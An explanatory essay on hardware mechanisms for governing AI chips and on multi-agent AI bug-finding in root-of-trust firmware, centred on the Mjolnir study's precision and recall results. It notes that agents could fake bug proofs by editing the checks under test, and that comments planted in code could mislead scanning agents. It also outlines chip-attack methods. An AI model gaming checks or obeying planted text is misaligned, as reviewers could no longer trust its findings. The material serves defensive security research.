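# Using AI to harden on-chip governance hardware and firmware

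## What is on-chip governance hardware, and what must be secure for it to work?

On-chip governance hardware consists of circuits and low-level programs inside an AI chip that report what the chip does or limit what it can do. One such governance mechanism might prove roughly where the chip is, another might stop the chip when a licence runs out, and another might count the computation it performs. Most current interest comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers take them there through third countries, and the enforcement agency has few resources to pursue the smugglers. Some researchers also hope that states could one day use the same mechanisms to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

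A governance mechanism is worth having only if the chip's owner cannot defeat it, and the owner has large advantages: physical possession, plenty of time and, if the owner is a state, laboratories that can open a chip and probe its wires. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that leading chips already contain many of the features governance would need, but that commercial versions are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Protecting chips against such attackers requires finding bugs, checking circuit designs, proving programs correct and attacking finished chips in the laboratory. AI tools can now do some of this work, and how much they can speed it up depends on what must be secure.

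### Location, licences and metering

Location reporting is the mechanism closest to real use, and its best-known method measures signal delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, then times how long the chip takes to answer with a cryptographic proof of its identity. If the round trip takes time t and signals travel at speed v, the chip is at most vt/2 away. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that at most 1,000 kilometres of cable separate the chip from the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that is enough to rule out China. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but making it look nearer would require a signal faster than light.

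Verifying a chip's location by timing its responses works only if the owner cannot copy the chip's secret key, because the server locates whatever device holds that key. An owner who can copy it can leave the copy on a computer in Malaysia and run the chip in Shenzhen, and the response times will still be consistent with a chip in Malaysia.

A location report can only show an authority that something is wrong, but an operating licence lets it respond remotely. A security module on the chip checks for a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews at intervals, and the chip stops working without a current one. CNAS compares this to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and suggests using it when an owner is found to have bought chips in breach of an export agreement or refuses a legally required check.

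Metering means counting the computation a chip performs. Engineers measure the size of an AI training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and some rules apply only to runs above a certain total. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report such runs. If chips could meter their own computation and sign the result, a developer could prove a run's total without letting inspectors into the data centre. But a large run uses thousands of chips, so a correct total depends on accurate counts from all of them.

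### The flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposed a single device, called flexHEG, that could do all of this. The design adds a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything it connects to. This processor can access all data and instructions going to and from the AI chip, and can encrypt and sign whatever leaves. It can therefore certify a general claim, such as that training a model took less than some amount of FLOP, while keeping the details private.

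Both processors and their memory would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which is itself hard to design. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, a separate circuit erases the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs claims. The circuit could optionally blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

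The rules are part of the firmware, the low-level software that runs on a chip's own control processors, so they can be changed. Depending on the arrangement, either the chip's owner alone or a group of states that must agree could change them. The guarantee processor could also require a firmware update about every three months and block the AI chip if none arrives. Because rival governments would have to trust the device, the whole design would be open source, and it would have to withstand attacks by states.

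Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. I think these two goals conflict more strongly than that suggests if a third party has to rely on the hardware, because a processor that can run any rule needs more code than a fixed counter, and more code means more places for a bug.

### What exists in December 2026

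FlexHEG remains a proposal. The closest product on the market is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, software that data-centre operators install to monitor their GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an early version that estimated a chip's location from communication delays to NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA made the product generally available in May (NVIDIA, 2026). A small open-source program on the host computer collects readings from each GPU and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service.

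In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs pointed out that the software can only observe a GPU, not disable it, and doubted that it would hinder smuggling, because operators could decline to install it. NVIDIA has since made it harder for some operators to decline. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, and put its coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs. A smuggler who never deals with NVIDIA can still leave it uninstalled. NVIDIA supports cryptographic integrity checks in Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin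 chips, while the older Hopper generation gets only monitoring.

The US Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking a legal condition of export. The bill dates from May 2025 and cleared committee on 26 March 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

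The first step would be modest. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the bill offered in June, gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. On-site audits or location checks through a landmark server would qualify. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. Eastland's sources described the later changes to the bill as minimal.

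The department would study stronger mechanisms within two years and could then take up to two more to impose them, if it imposes any. Rehman (2026), writing as a layperson in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that this could mean a wait of about four years, and that the 2025 version of the bill had allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law instead objects that location checks are untested at scale. It warns that owners can easily spoof methods that rely on a chip's own report of its position or on the layout of the network.

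For the next few years, enforcement would depend on keys and start-up code in chips that are already designed. Neither Fleet Intelligence nor the June text includes mandatory licences or metering.

### The chain of trust

An official who reads a report from a chip abroad sees only data sent over a network. Trust in that data depends on a chain of checks that starts in the chip's hardware, and the consequences of a failure depend on which check fails.

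**Keys.** The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys and checks all other firmware before it runs. Each chip gets a private key during manufacture, and that key never leaves the chip. The maker issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Only the private key can produce the chip's signatures, which anyone with the public key can check. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* explains that, in the switches connecting its GB200 systems, each component that reports on itself has such a key, with a chain of certificates leading up to NVIDIA's certificate authority. Anyone who obtains a chip's private key can sign any report as that chip. The maker can revoke that chip's certificate, but revoking certificates one at a time doesn't help if an attacker can extract the key from every chip of that model.

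**Boot ROM.** When the chip powers on, it first runs a short program stored in read-only memory. That program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way, a process called secure boot. A flaw in the boot ROM that lets unsigned code run defeats every later check, because the attacker's code now does the checking.

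**Firmware.** Genuine firmware that passes every signature check can still contain bugs, which an attacker can exploit after start-up to take control of it. Old versions are also dangerous because their signatures remain valid after the maker finds security holes in them, so the chip needs a record of the oldest version it may accept.

The **governance logic** sits above the general firmware and measures delay, checks licences or counts operations. If it counts the wrong thing, the reported number will be wrong even if the rest of the chain works correctly.

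**Attestation and the verifier.** Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it runs, which an outsider can check. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the firmware changes, and signs it. In Fleet Intelligence, a program on the host sends this evidence to a verification service daily or on demand. The service compares it with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The owner controls the host and can block the evidence, but can't alter it undetected without the signing key.

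Passing an attestation check identifies the firmware that the chip measured, but it does not show that the firmware is free of bugs or that nobody has hijacked it since. The result also depends on the verifier. Wrong reference values would let bad firmware pass, and an attacker could replay old messages to a verifier that accepts them. NVIDIA supplies the keys, the reference values and the verification service for its own chips. An American regulator may accept that, but a rival government probably would not, which explains why flexHEG requires open designs.

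### How hard the owner tries

How strong each link must be depends on the attacker. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A minimally adversarial owner presumably has little reason to cheat, so good commercial security with prompt updates may be enough. A covertly adversarial owner will cheat if they expect not to be caught. Tamper-evident chips, on which any interference leaves a lasting mark, help in this setting, and CNAS thinks they could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. An openly adversarial owner does not care about leaving marks and may refuse inspectors altogether, so the chip itself has to resist tampering. CNAS suggests working up through these levels in stages and estimates development times of 18 months to four years.

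It also matters how well an attack scales. A laboratory attack that takes a week per chip would take 10,000 weeks of work on 10,000 chips, while a software exploit could work on all of them within a day. But if the laboratory attack extracts a secret shared by every chip of that model, it scales just as well. Huizenga's text would have the Commerce Department estimate the cost of tampering "at-scale".

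### From specification to finished chip

A chip begins as a specification, which should state exactly what the circuit must and must not do. In practice, much of it is prose and diagrams, and engineers use their judgement to fill the gaps. They then write the design as source code at register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data moves between storage elements on each clock cycle.

Verification begins while the RTL is still being written and continues afterward. Engineers simulate the RTL on many inputs, and for critical parts they use mathematical tools that cover all possible inputs. Other software turns the RTL into a network of logic gates and then into a physical layout of transistors and wires. At tape-out, engineers send the finished design to the factory, and changes after that are expensive. The factory makes a set of masks, which are stencils for printing each layer of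 the circuit, and uses them to fabricate the wafers.

The last stage is testing. Engineers check for manufacturing defects using built-in test circuits that can read and set the chip's internal state. If those circuits remain accessible after the chip leaves the factory, an owner may be able to use them to read the chip's keys. The maker also has to install each chip's keys without letting anyone copy them.

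After tape-out, when a chip's finished design is sent for manufacturing, the maker can usually fix flaws in the firmware but not in the circuits or boot ROM. Circuits are physical patterns of transistors and metal, and the boot ROM's contents are part of the same pattern, so no download can rewrite them. The maker can correct the masks for future chips, but owners will still have the flawed ones. Firmware is normally stored in rewritable memory, where a signed update can replace it. An update can sometimes also avoid a circuit flaw by never using the feature that triggers it.

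Firmware updates cannot make a leaked key secret again, and an attacker who can use a bug to block updates may be able to block the fix for that bug. An owner who benefits from a vulnerability will also decline to install the fix, which is why CNAS and Petrie et al. both want chips that stop working without current firmware.

### A licence block as a worked example

A small imaginary mechanism makes these dangers concrete. A licence block holds a counter, C, of the operations that the chip may still perform. To get more, the block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer. The issuer returns a signed licence that contains the same number and a grant of N operations. The block follows these rules:

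- If the signature is valid and the random number is the current one, C becomes C + N, and the block discards the random number.
- Each operation reduces C by 1.
- When C is 0, computation stops.

The fresh random number prevents the owner from reusing a licence. If the number is long and unpredictable, it also ties the licence to the chip that requested it. In one possible design, firmware checks the signature and the random number, while circuits hold the counter and the switch that stops computation.

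The designer of even this simple device must decide what it counts and what happens when the power fails. On a chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, a 64-bit counter of single operations would run through its range in about five hours, so the block should count something larger, such as whole matrix instructions. If the counter restarts at zero after a power failure, the owner loses credit. If it restarts from a value in ordinary external memory, the owner can save a high value and restore it indefinitely.

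The table lists the main ways the block could fail. Two of them involve physical attacks on a running chip. Side-channel attacks extract secret data from physical traces of a computation, such as power use or timing, while fault injection disturbs the chip so that it skips or corrupts a step. A wrong specification is the hardest flaw to notice, because a chip with this flaw passes every test that engineers derive from the specification.

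| Flaw class | How it could defeat the licence block | Repair after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit logic | Subtracting 1 at zero wraps the counter round to its largest value | New chips only, unless firmware can avoid the case |
| Firmware logic | The code forgets to discard the random number, so one licence works many times | Signed update, unless the code is in ROM |
| Memory safety | An overlong licence message overwrites nearby memory and runs the owner's code | Signed update, unless the code is in ROM |
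| Side channels | Power measurements reveal the chip's signing key, and another computer then poses as the chip | Sometimes an update can reduce the leak; a leaked key stays leaked |
| Fault injection | A dip in voltage at the right instant makes the firmware accept a false signature | Partial: an update can add repeated checks |
| Physical tampering | The owner opens the chip and cuts the wire that carries the stop signal | None by update; needs a protective enclosure or inspections |
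| Altered chips | Someone in the supply chain adds a hidden circuit that refills the counter | Replacement of the chip |
| Wrong specification | The rules count matrix instructions only, and the owner moves the work to circuits that nobody meters | Update if the rule is in firmware; new chips if it is in circuits |

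## Can AI find security bugs in a chip's root of trust?

Unlike a flaw in a licence counter, which defeats one governance mechanism, a flaw in the root of trust can defeat all of them. Updates cannot repair the boot ROM or the circuits, so the maker has to find flaws there before tape-out.

AI agents can now do part of this search. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools and reads the results before taking its next step. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of such agents on three open-source roots of trust. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of its findings as previously unknown security bugs. However, the system found at most half of the bugs on a separate list of 34 known ones.

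Four of the five authors did the work at Google, and one now lists an affiliation with Caliptra, one of the projects tested. They know this code very well, which probably helped the system. No independent researchers have repeated the result yet.

### The three projects

Caliptra is a root of trust inside larger data-centre chips. Its firmware starts in three stages: a ROM, a short piece of updatable code, and a "runtime" that stays active afterwards. The runtime answers more than 100 kinds of command, which the rest of the chip leaves in a shared area of memory called the mailbox. Hardware controls access to the mailbox, but the firmware has to determine which commands each requester may issue.

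OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks. MacDonald and colleagues examined Earl Grey, a version of OpenTitan that is a separate security chip. Its ROM checks the first updatable boot stage, which then checks the owner's firmware and limits what that firmware can access. OpenPRoT is firmware for a chip that checks a server's other components before letting them start.

None of the three contains a licence check or a meter. But Caliptra is meant for the kind of chip that governance would target, and Petrie and colleagues want governance hardware to be open source, so a real mechanism could well be built on code like this.

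### Why these bugs are hard to recognise

Automated bug finding in ordinary software relies heavily on crashes. A tool runs the program on a huge number of inputs and looks for crashes or warnings from a memory checker. But many root-of-trust bugs never cause a crash. For instance, Caliptra's runtime accepted certain mailbox commands without checking whether the caller had the necessary privileges. The code ran normally and carried out the commands, even for callers that should not have been allowed to issue them.

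Of the 34 known Caliptra bugs in the study, 15 are of this sort: missing permission checks, weak authentication, faulty signature checks, and races in which data changes after it is checked but before it is used. To notice them, an agent must know which callers and inputs each part of the firmware trusts.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake, because root-of-trust code is full of deliberate safeguards that look like errors. OpenTitan's first updatable stage compares a value, then immediately compares it again. It stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4, where most programs would use 1 and 0. These numbers differ in eight bits, so a disturbance that flips one bit cannot turn "false" into "true". An agent that doesn't know about these safeguards will report the second comparison as redundant and overlook places where one is missing.

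Finally, an agent usually has no chip to test on, so it has to send commands and firmware images to a simulation of the hardware through the project's existing test programs.

The results depend heavily on what counts as a bug. MacDonald and colleagues count a flaw if attacker-controlled input can break one of the project's security objectives. They also count code that lacks a safeguard required by the project's threat model (a written account of what a system must protect, and from whom), even if exploiting the gap would also require a physical attack. This broad definition suits governance because the attacker may own both the chip and a laboratory.

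### How Mjolnir works

A person first writes a threat model of at most 90 lines, listing the project's trust boundaries, its secrets and the main threats. Every agent that looks for or judges bugs receives it. For the licence block described earlier, the threat model would need to include the rule that only the licence issuer may raise the counter, because an agent could hardly infer that rule from code that breaks it.

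A "project expert" agent then reads the documentation, build files and source code, and writes a summary for the other agents. The summary covers the start-up stages, the trust boundaries and the deliberate safeguards that could look like mistakes. Other agents can ask the expert questions later.

Next, a separate auditor agent examines each source file, with many running in parallel. Each auditor sees its whole file and can search the rest of the project for functions that call the file's code or that the code calls. Its instructions are to look for particular kinds of flaw, such as arithmetic errors, unchecked input, timing leaks and secrets that stay in memory after use. It is also instructed to ignore crashes that only reset the chip, unless they corrupt something that survives the reset.

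Another agent merges reports that share a cause, and a sceptical reviewer agent checks those that remain. The reviewer must assume that any code it cannot find is safe, and it can call a finding exploitable only if it builds a step-by-step argument from the source code.

Findings that survive go to an agent that tries to write a proof of concept, a test showing that the reported bug occurs in the unmodified code. The test may supply any input an attacker could, but it may not alter the firmware. Otherwise, the agent could appear to demonstrate a bug by weakening the check that prevents it. A program that doesn't use a language model therefore inspects what the agent did. It marks the proof as unverified if the agent ran no test or edited anything other than test code.

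That filter is coarse. For example, it treats build files as test code, so a proof could in principle turn off a security check through a build setting. The sceptical reviewer therefore looks at each finding again, this time with the test and its output. It rejects tests that replace the code in question or that would pass whether or not the bug existed. A failed proof does not close a finding by itself, since the simulation may be unable to reproduce the conditions for the bug.

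Earlier systems for ordinary software also search, review and reproduce, so MacDonald and colleagues do not claim that this sequence is new. Their contribution is to give every stage the project's own threat model, conventions and test tools. The same agents also read circuit source code (RTL), with different guidance and with tests that simulate one module of the chip.

### How many of the reports were right

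A bug finder's precision is the share of its reports that are real bugs, and its recall is the share of existing bugs that it finds. If a chip has many bugs and a tool correctly reports only one, the tool has perfect precision but low recall.

To measure precision, MacDonald and colleagues ran Mjolnir on Caliptra's runtime firmware with three models: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. For comparison, they also ran Flash as a single agent on the same code, with a general security prompt and none of Mjolnir's stages. Three Caliptra maintainers labelled findings without knowing which set-up had produced them. Where a set-up produced more than 20 findings per run, they labelled a random sample of four from each run.

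| Set-up, three runs each | Findings per run | Labelled real / false | Precision | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mjolnir, Flash | 8 | 24 / 0 | 100% | $180.03 |
| Mjolnir, Flash, no threat model | 7 | 16 / 5 | 76.2% | $162.02 |
| Mjolnir, Flash, no project expert | 8.3 | 20 / 5 | 80% | $214.57 |
| Mjolnir, Argon | 22.7 | 10 / 2 (sample) | 83.3% | $31.16 |
| Mjolnir, Sonnet | 1 | 3 / 0 | 100% | $7.62 |
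| Single agent, file by file, Flash | 33 | 9 / 3 (sample) | 75% | $4.60 |
| Single agent, file by file, Flash, no threat model | 26.3 | 9 / 3 (sample) | 75% | $4.29 |
| Single agent, whole directory, Flash | 4.7 | 11 / 3 | 78.6% | $3.50 |
| Single agent, whole directory, Flash, no threat model | 5 | 10 / 5 | 66.7% | $3.79 |

With Flash, Mjolnir had 24 true positives and no false positives, a precision of 100%, compared with 66.7–78.6% for the single agents. Much of the difference seems to have come from the project context, because when MacDonald and colleagues removed either the threat model or the project expert, the system began to report documented conventions as security holes.

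The counts are small, though. The best single agent would have had a perfect score without its three false reports. Argon's 83.3% also has no fair comparison, because nobody ran a single-agent setup with Argon on this firmware.

High precision also meant fewer findings. The single agent that read file by file produced 33 findings per run. If three quarters were real, it found about 25 real bugs for less than $5, compared with eight for $180 from the high-precision approach. This overstates the single agent's advantage because it had no step to merge duplicates, and the 75% comes from a sample of only 12. Still, a team preparing a tape-out should probably tolerate many more false reports than a volunteer maintainer would, because a missed bug in a boot ROM lasts as long as the chip, while a false report only takes some time to check.

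The total of 64 needs a similar adjustment. Of those findings, 37 came from the nine runs on Caliptra's runtime and 27 from single scans of five other targets. MacDonald and colleagues did not remove duplicates across runs, so the total counts some bugs more than once. When they matched findings by location, Flash's 24 came down to 16 different issues. Sonnet's three findings can add at most one more, and Argon's ten confirmed findings at most ten. Adding the 27 from the other targets gives roughly 43 to 54 different bugs, which is still a lot for security code.

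### When experts disagree about what a bug is

The percentages are less reliable than they look because maintainers often disagreed on the labels. More than one maintainer labelled 56 of the findings, and their labels matched only 51% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.04.

The reviewers disagreed mostly about what counts as a real bug. The second reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a flaw on its own, and less to missing safeguards. They rejected 32 of the 56 findings, more than half, while the main reviewer rejected 15.

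MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disputed cases themselves by checking the source code and the threat model, and ruled that 20 were real. Six of Mjolnir's 24 successes with Flash depend on those rulings. Leaving out every disputed finding doesn't change the ranking. Mjolnir still has a perfect score, now 18 out of 18, and the best single agent rises to 81.8%. On another part of Caliptra, the firmware of its control unit, two maintainers agreed on eight of ten findings.

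The main reviewer's standard seems right for governance. A missing safeguard against fault injection matters little when the chip is in a guarded data centre and its owner wants it to be secure, but an owner who wants to attack the chip may be able to break in through that gap. Still, the low agreement means that a regulator could not use "zero open findings" as a clear standard, because competent reviewers would disagree about what counts as a finding.

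### How many bugs it missed

Nobody can measure recall on undiscovered bugs without knowing how many there are, so MacDonald and colleagues used bugs that other people had since found. They took a March 2026 release of Caliptra's core firmware, went through all 295 changes that developers merged from then until late October, and picked out those that fixed a security flaw already present in the release. All the fixes came after both Gemini models' stated training cutoffs, so they should not be in the models' training data.

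This produced 34 bugs. Five have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVEs), maintainers fixed 22 without one, and seven were "hardening" fixes, such as wiping a secret from memory after use. Each system scanned the release once with each model. The comparison column shows the best single agent for each model.

| Type of known bug | Total | Mjolnir, Flash | Best single agent, Flash | Mjolnir, Argon | Best single agent, Argon |
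|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a CVE | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Other maintainer fixes | 22 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Hardening | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 12 |

Mjolnir found 10 of the 34 bugs (29%) with Flash and 17 (50%) with Argon. The best single agents found 21% and 35%, respectively. Mjolnir did well on the five bugs serious enough for a public advisory, although an early prototype of it had originally discovered one of them.

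Changing the model made a bigger difference than adding the pipeline. A single agent with Argon found 12 bugs, while the full Mjolnir pipeline found 10 with Flash and 17 with Argon. Each set-up was run only once, so the gap between 10 and 12 could be luck, but the gap between 10 and 17 is larger. This is encouraging for anyone still designing a chip, because they can fix the bugs that better models find. But the boot ROM in a finished chip stays as it is while the models available to attackers improve, so a scan in 2029 may find bugs that a scan in 2026 missed.

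The set of 34 bugs also includes only those that somebody found within about seven months, so recall could be lower on bugs that nobody has found yet.

**The reviewer dismissed real bugs.** With Flash, Mjolnir's auditors found 18 of the 34 bugs, but the review stages then dismissed eight of those 18 as false or not exploitable, including one with a CVE. Argon's auditors found 19, and its reviewer dismissed two. Sceptical review raises precision but lowers recall, and it lowers recall a great deal with the weaker model.

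This loss is easy to reduce because Mjolnir records every dismissed finding and the reason for dismissing it. On Caliptra's runtime, Flash's auditors produced about 30 candidates per run, of which about nine survived. A person could read the other 21 or so, which would be worth the time for code that will become permanent.

Neither model's final list included any of the seven hardening fixes. Flash's auditors noticed three and Argon's noticed two, but the reviewer dismissed them all. Argon's reviewer reasoned that secrets left in memory were harmless because an attacker could not read them. The maintainers fixed the code anyway, presumably because another flaw might let an attacker read them.

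Human reviewers routinely check these safeguards. When the security company NCC Group (2023) reviewed firmware for Microsoft, its stated aims included checking that the code cleared cryptographic material from memory after use and assessing the countermeasures against fault injection. On this evidence, AI review can't replace that part of a human audit.

Both models missed the same ten of the 22 ordinary maintainer fixes. Most of these involved a check that an outside standard requires, or a protection that must stay in force when the chip resets. The code does not contain these requirements, so an agent that reads one file at a time has little chance of noticing them. An obvious thing to try would be giving the agent the relevant standards along with the threat model.

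### Findings change from run to run

Language models' output is partly random, so two scans of identical code can give different results. In five runs with Flash on Caliptra's runtime, Mjolnir reported 25 different issues. Three appeared in all five runs, and 16 appeared in only one.

This result suggests that more runs would find more issues. Chao's lower bound, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed, is based on the number of species caught once and the number caught twice. With 16 issues seen once and five seen twice across five runs, it gives (4/5) × 16² / (2 × 5), or about 20 further issues that Flash would eventually report. This is only a rough estimate, because nobody has labelled all of these issues and the matching between runs is approximate.

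Using several models might help too. Across three runs each, Argon left 35 different issues open, Flash 16 and Sonnet 3. Of the 44 distinct issues, 36 came from only one model. But Argon found every known bug that Flash found, so adding Flash's scan would not have caught any more of them.

A single clean scan is therefore very weak evidence that a governance mechanism is secure. On Caliptra's DPE, the component that derives identities for other parts of the chip, Flash's auditors flagged seven possible bugs and the reviewer dismissed them all. The code may be very secure, or the scan may have missed its bugs, and we can't tell which from this result.

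### Tests without a production chip

Mjolnir has never tested its findings on a production chip. Its firmware tests run on an ordinary computer, against a model of the hardware or against "mocks", simple stand-ins for missing parts. Its circuit tests simulate one module at a time.

Testing in simulation can make a false bug look real or leave a real one unverified. Maintainers of the Caliptra control-unit firmware rejected one finding because the real circuits block an access that the mock had allowed. In OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, maintainers confirmed three bugs that the simulation could not reach and for which Mjolnir had no verified test. Because the simulations do not include physical disturbances, they also cannot verify a proof of concept for a missing safeguard against fault injection.

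MacDonald and colleagues suggest FPGAs as a next step. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, so it can run a whole chip design before manufacture. Testing on one would catch more interactions between firmware and hardware, but it does not have the final chip's electrical behaviour.

### Cost and everyday use

The other five targets received one scan each, all with Flash.

| Target | Confirmed | False | Cost |
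|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra control-unit firmware | 9 | 1 | $113.89 |
| Caliptra DPE | 0 | 0 | $39.36 |
| OpenTitan, first updatable stage | 3 | 0 | $47.34 |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey, circuit code | 5 | 0 | $146.16 |
| OpenPRoT services | 10 | 1 | $60.46 |

Together these scans cost $407 in model fees and led to 27 confirmed bugs, or about $15 per bug. A scan of Caliptra's runtime took about two hours with either Gemini model. Argon costs more per token than Flash, but its run cost about a sixth as much because it read far less text.

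At these prices a project can afford to scan every change. Mjolnir is now part of the development process for three root-of-trust repositories, and in four months it has scanned over 800 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval). MacDonald and colleagues do not report how many bugs these scans stopped. The tighter limit is now people's time, because someone has to write the threat model, judge each finding and repair the code.

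Two details of Mjolnir matter especially for governance. It assumes that nobody has planted text in the code to mislead the agents, such as a comment that tells them to ignore a function. That assumption may be reasonable for a company scanning its own work, but not for one government examining another's firmware. Mjolnir also normally sends the source code to an AI company. A chip maker that won't share its code this way can run an open-weight model on its own computers, but the published results all come from commercial models.

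### How this compares with ordinary software

AI bug finding is further along in general software. In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the US defence research agency DARPA, autonomous systems searched open-source C and Java programs for planted bugs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of 63 planted bugs, or 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43 and also found 18 real bugs. The 86% is not directly comparable with Mjolnir's 50%, because it pools seven systems and the bugs were easier to confirm. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a team proved a bug by submitting an input that made the program behave abnormally, for instance by crashing, and the organisers did not score projects that lacked ready-made test programs.

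Companies have since moved from contests to routine use. Google's agent Big Sleep found its first real vulnerability by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*, and in 2025 Google Cloud said the agent had helped find a flaw in the SQLite database that only attackers had known about. The numbers became much larger in 2026. SecurityWeek reported that two releases of the Chrome browser contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 releases combined, and that Google attributed the increase to AI agents. Google's security subsidiary Mandiant found over 100 verified high-severity flaws in two days during one investigation, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. Mjolnir found only a few dozen bugs, but it scanned just 72,000 lines of code, and a root of trust has fewer places for bugs than a browser.

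### What hardware contests can and cannot show

Before Mjolnir, much of the evidence about AI and hardware bugs came from contests in which organisers plant bugs in the RTL of an open-source chip design and ask teams to find them. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) used such contests to compare simulation, mathematical checking, automated style checks, language models and fuzzing (feeding a design large numbers of varied inputs). It found that these methods expose different classes of flaw, so a language model works better alongside the older tools than in place of them.

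MARVEL, an earlier multi-agent system, combines several of these methods. A supervising agent identifies the security objectives of a design, then passes each file to specialist agents. One runs a style checker, one writes formal properties for a tool to check, one compares the code with a catalogue of known weaknesses, and others simulate the design or look for anomalies. MARVEL was tried on a contest design derived from OpenTitan.

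The problem with contest designs is that the original code, without the planted bugs, is public. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) showed how much access to the original can help. It tested two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 50 planted bugs from three OpenTitan contests. The models found 83% of the bugs when given a list of the differences between the original and altered code, and 75–77% when given the altered code and a search tool that could retrieve similar passages from the original.

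Rostami and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the code to look different but do the same thing. Recall fell to 54% for the models with the list of differences, and to 49% for those with the search tool and a catalogue of weaknesses. Precision dropped from almost 70% to about 15%, or five to six false reports for every real bug. They concluded that the models had mostly been comparing versions and doing little security reasoning.

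That conclusion is partly right. The models clearly benefited from the original code, so high contest scores are weak evidence of how a tool would perform on a new chip, which has no clean version for comparison. But the rewriting also made the task harder by scattering or obscuring clues that an analyst could legitimately use, and the models still found around half of the bugs. The test does not show whether MARVEL itself relied on the shortcut, although its design helped inspire the experiment's detectors.

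Mjolnir's results do not have this weakness. Each scan had access to only one version of the code, without its history or the web, and no corrected version existed anywhere for a previously unknown bug. The five confirmed bugs in Earl Grey's circuit code are therefore better evidence of AI's ability to find bugs in RTL than a high contest score. But they come from one scan of one design, and nobody knows how many other bugs that scan missed.

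## Can AI check that a circuit obeys its security rules?

A scan like Mjolnir's can find bugs in a circuit, but it can't show that none remain. Model checking can show that a design never breaks a particular rule, by automatically searching for any reachable state that does. Someone must first write each rule in a formal language, which is slow and takes expertise. Language models can now draft these rules. In tests so far, the drafts are usually valid code, but they miss most bugs unless people also supply a good deal of security knowledge.

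Faster checking could shorten a chip's development schedule. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification takes 60–70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. It also cites a 2024 industry survey in which chip projects, at their peak, averaged over 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers.

### Simulation and model checking

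Most verification is simulation. Engineers write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the RTL on each clock cycle and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Simulation covers only the inputs that engineers chose or a random generator produced. If a faulty licence block accepted one particular 64-bit value as a master password, random tests running at a billion per second would take almost 600 years, on average, to hit it.

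Model checking considers all inputs. It treats the circuit as a set of states. A state is the value of every storage bit at one clock cycle. The RTL determines which states can come next for each input, and the reachable states are those the circuit can get to after a reset. If a reachable state breaks the rule, the tool returns a counterexample, which is a cycle-by-cycle list of inputs that leads from reset to the violation. An engineer can replay it in simulation to see what went wrong.

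The number of possible states doubles with every storage bit. A licence block with a 64-bit counter and a 128-bit random number already has 2<sup>192</sup> possible states, about 6 × 10<sup>57</sup>. Modern tools therefore describe whole sets of states as logical formulas and pass these to a solver, rather than visiting states one at a time.

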